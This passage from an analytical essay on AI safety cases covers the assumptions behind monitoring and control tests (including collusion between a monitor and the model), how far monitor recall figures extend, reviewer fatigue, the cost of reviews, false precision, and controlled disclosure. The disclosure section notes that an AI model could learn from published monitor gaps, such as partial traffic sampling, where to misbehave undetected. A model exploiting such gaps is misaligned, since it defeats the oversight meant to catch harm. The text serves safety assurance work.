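Stelling and colleagues criticised at least one company framework for not spelling out the assumptions behind automated monitoring and control tests. The assumptions they give as examples include faithful written reasoning by the model, a sufficiently skilled red team, and no collusion between the monitor and the model. Laboratories can partly measure each assumption, but the last is close to a claim that a hidden property is absent, so a test that finds no collusion supports it only weakly.

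A recall figure also applies only to the kind of harm tested. In Huang's telecom study, a monitor trained on the benchmark's pass-or-fail scores caught 161 of 231 failed runs but none of the 30 runs in which the agent wrongly restored a line. When Huang trained it on that violation, it caught 22 of the 30. An author who writes that "the monitor has 70% recall" should therefore state which failures that figure covers.

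The same applies to human reviewers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an AI system may produce more output than people can realistically review, and that reviewers get tired and work under time pressure. If a laboratory measures its reviewers' performance on ten cases a day, the result may not hold for the hundred a day they may face in use.

### Cost, false precision and secrecy

The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months and covered only one round of criticism. A developer that replaces its models every few weeks could not wait three months for each review. Brömme also notes that extra signatures and review steps add work, and that recording more events can create privacy problems.

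This objection applies strongly to repeating a full outside review for every model version, but only weakly to labels and automatic connection tests, which take little effort once set up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, accept that a system with a lower risk of harm needs less confidence and therefore less assurance work. Safeguards can also save effort elsewhere. Sohail and Haider's safeguards added about 1.5 seconds to each action, but the system completed more tasks with them, partly because specific error messages helped the model correct its requests.

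The second objection is that the numbers will look more exact than they are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate overall confidence for a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed about 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about AI, and a complete safety case has many more components. They still found that trying to estimate confidence could improve the argument, because it makes the safety case's writers examine each part.

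A reasonable reply is to use numbers only where someone has counted something. The invented example above gives rates for the model and the monitor but no probability that the first claim is true, because one can't be calculated from 60 hours of failed escape attempts. An author who needs that probability for a calculation like the one for the unchecked boundary has to estimate it and label the estimate as a judgement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rated evidence in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because any figures would have been highly subjective. Verbal ratings cause problems too, as the dispute over Anthropic's "very low" and "low" ratings shows, but they don't imply that anyone took a measurement.

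The most difficult objection is that a list of assumptions, check dates and voiding events would help an attacker, or a model that later reads it. Either could learn where to misbehave from an entry recording that the monitor samples only part of the traffic. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public risk report for this reason. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend controlled disclosure, in which the developer states publicly that further evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument, and shows the evidence to trusted reviewers where possible.

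This works better for some entries than for others. A label, the date of the last check and a count of trials reveal little. The location of a gap should stay confidential until someone fixes the gap. Whether to mark the claims that have confidential caveats is a harder choice, because the marks would help honest readers decide which claims to discount but would also help attackers decide where to look. If a developer decides against marking them, the reviewers who saw the caveats could publish their own judgement of whether the conclusion still holds, as METR was free to do in November.
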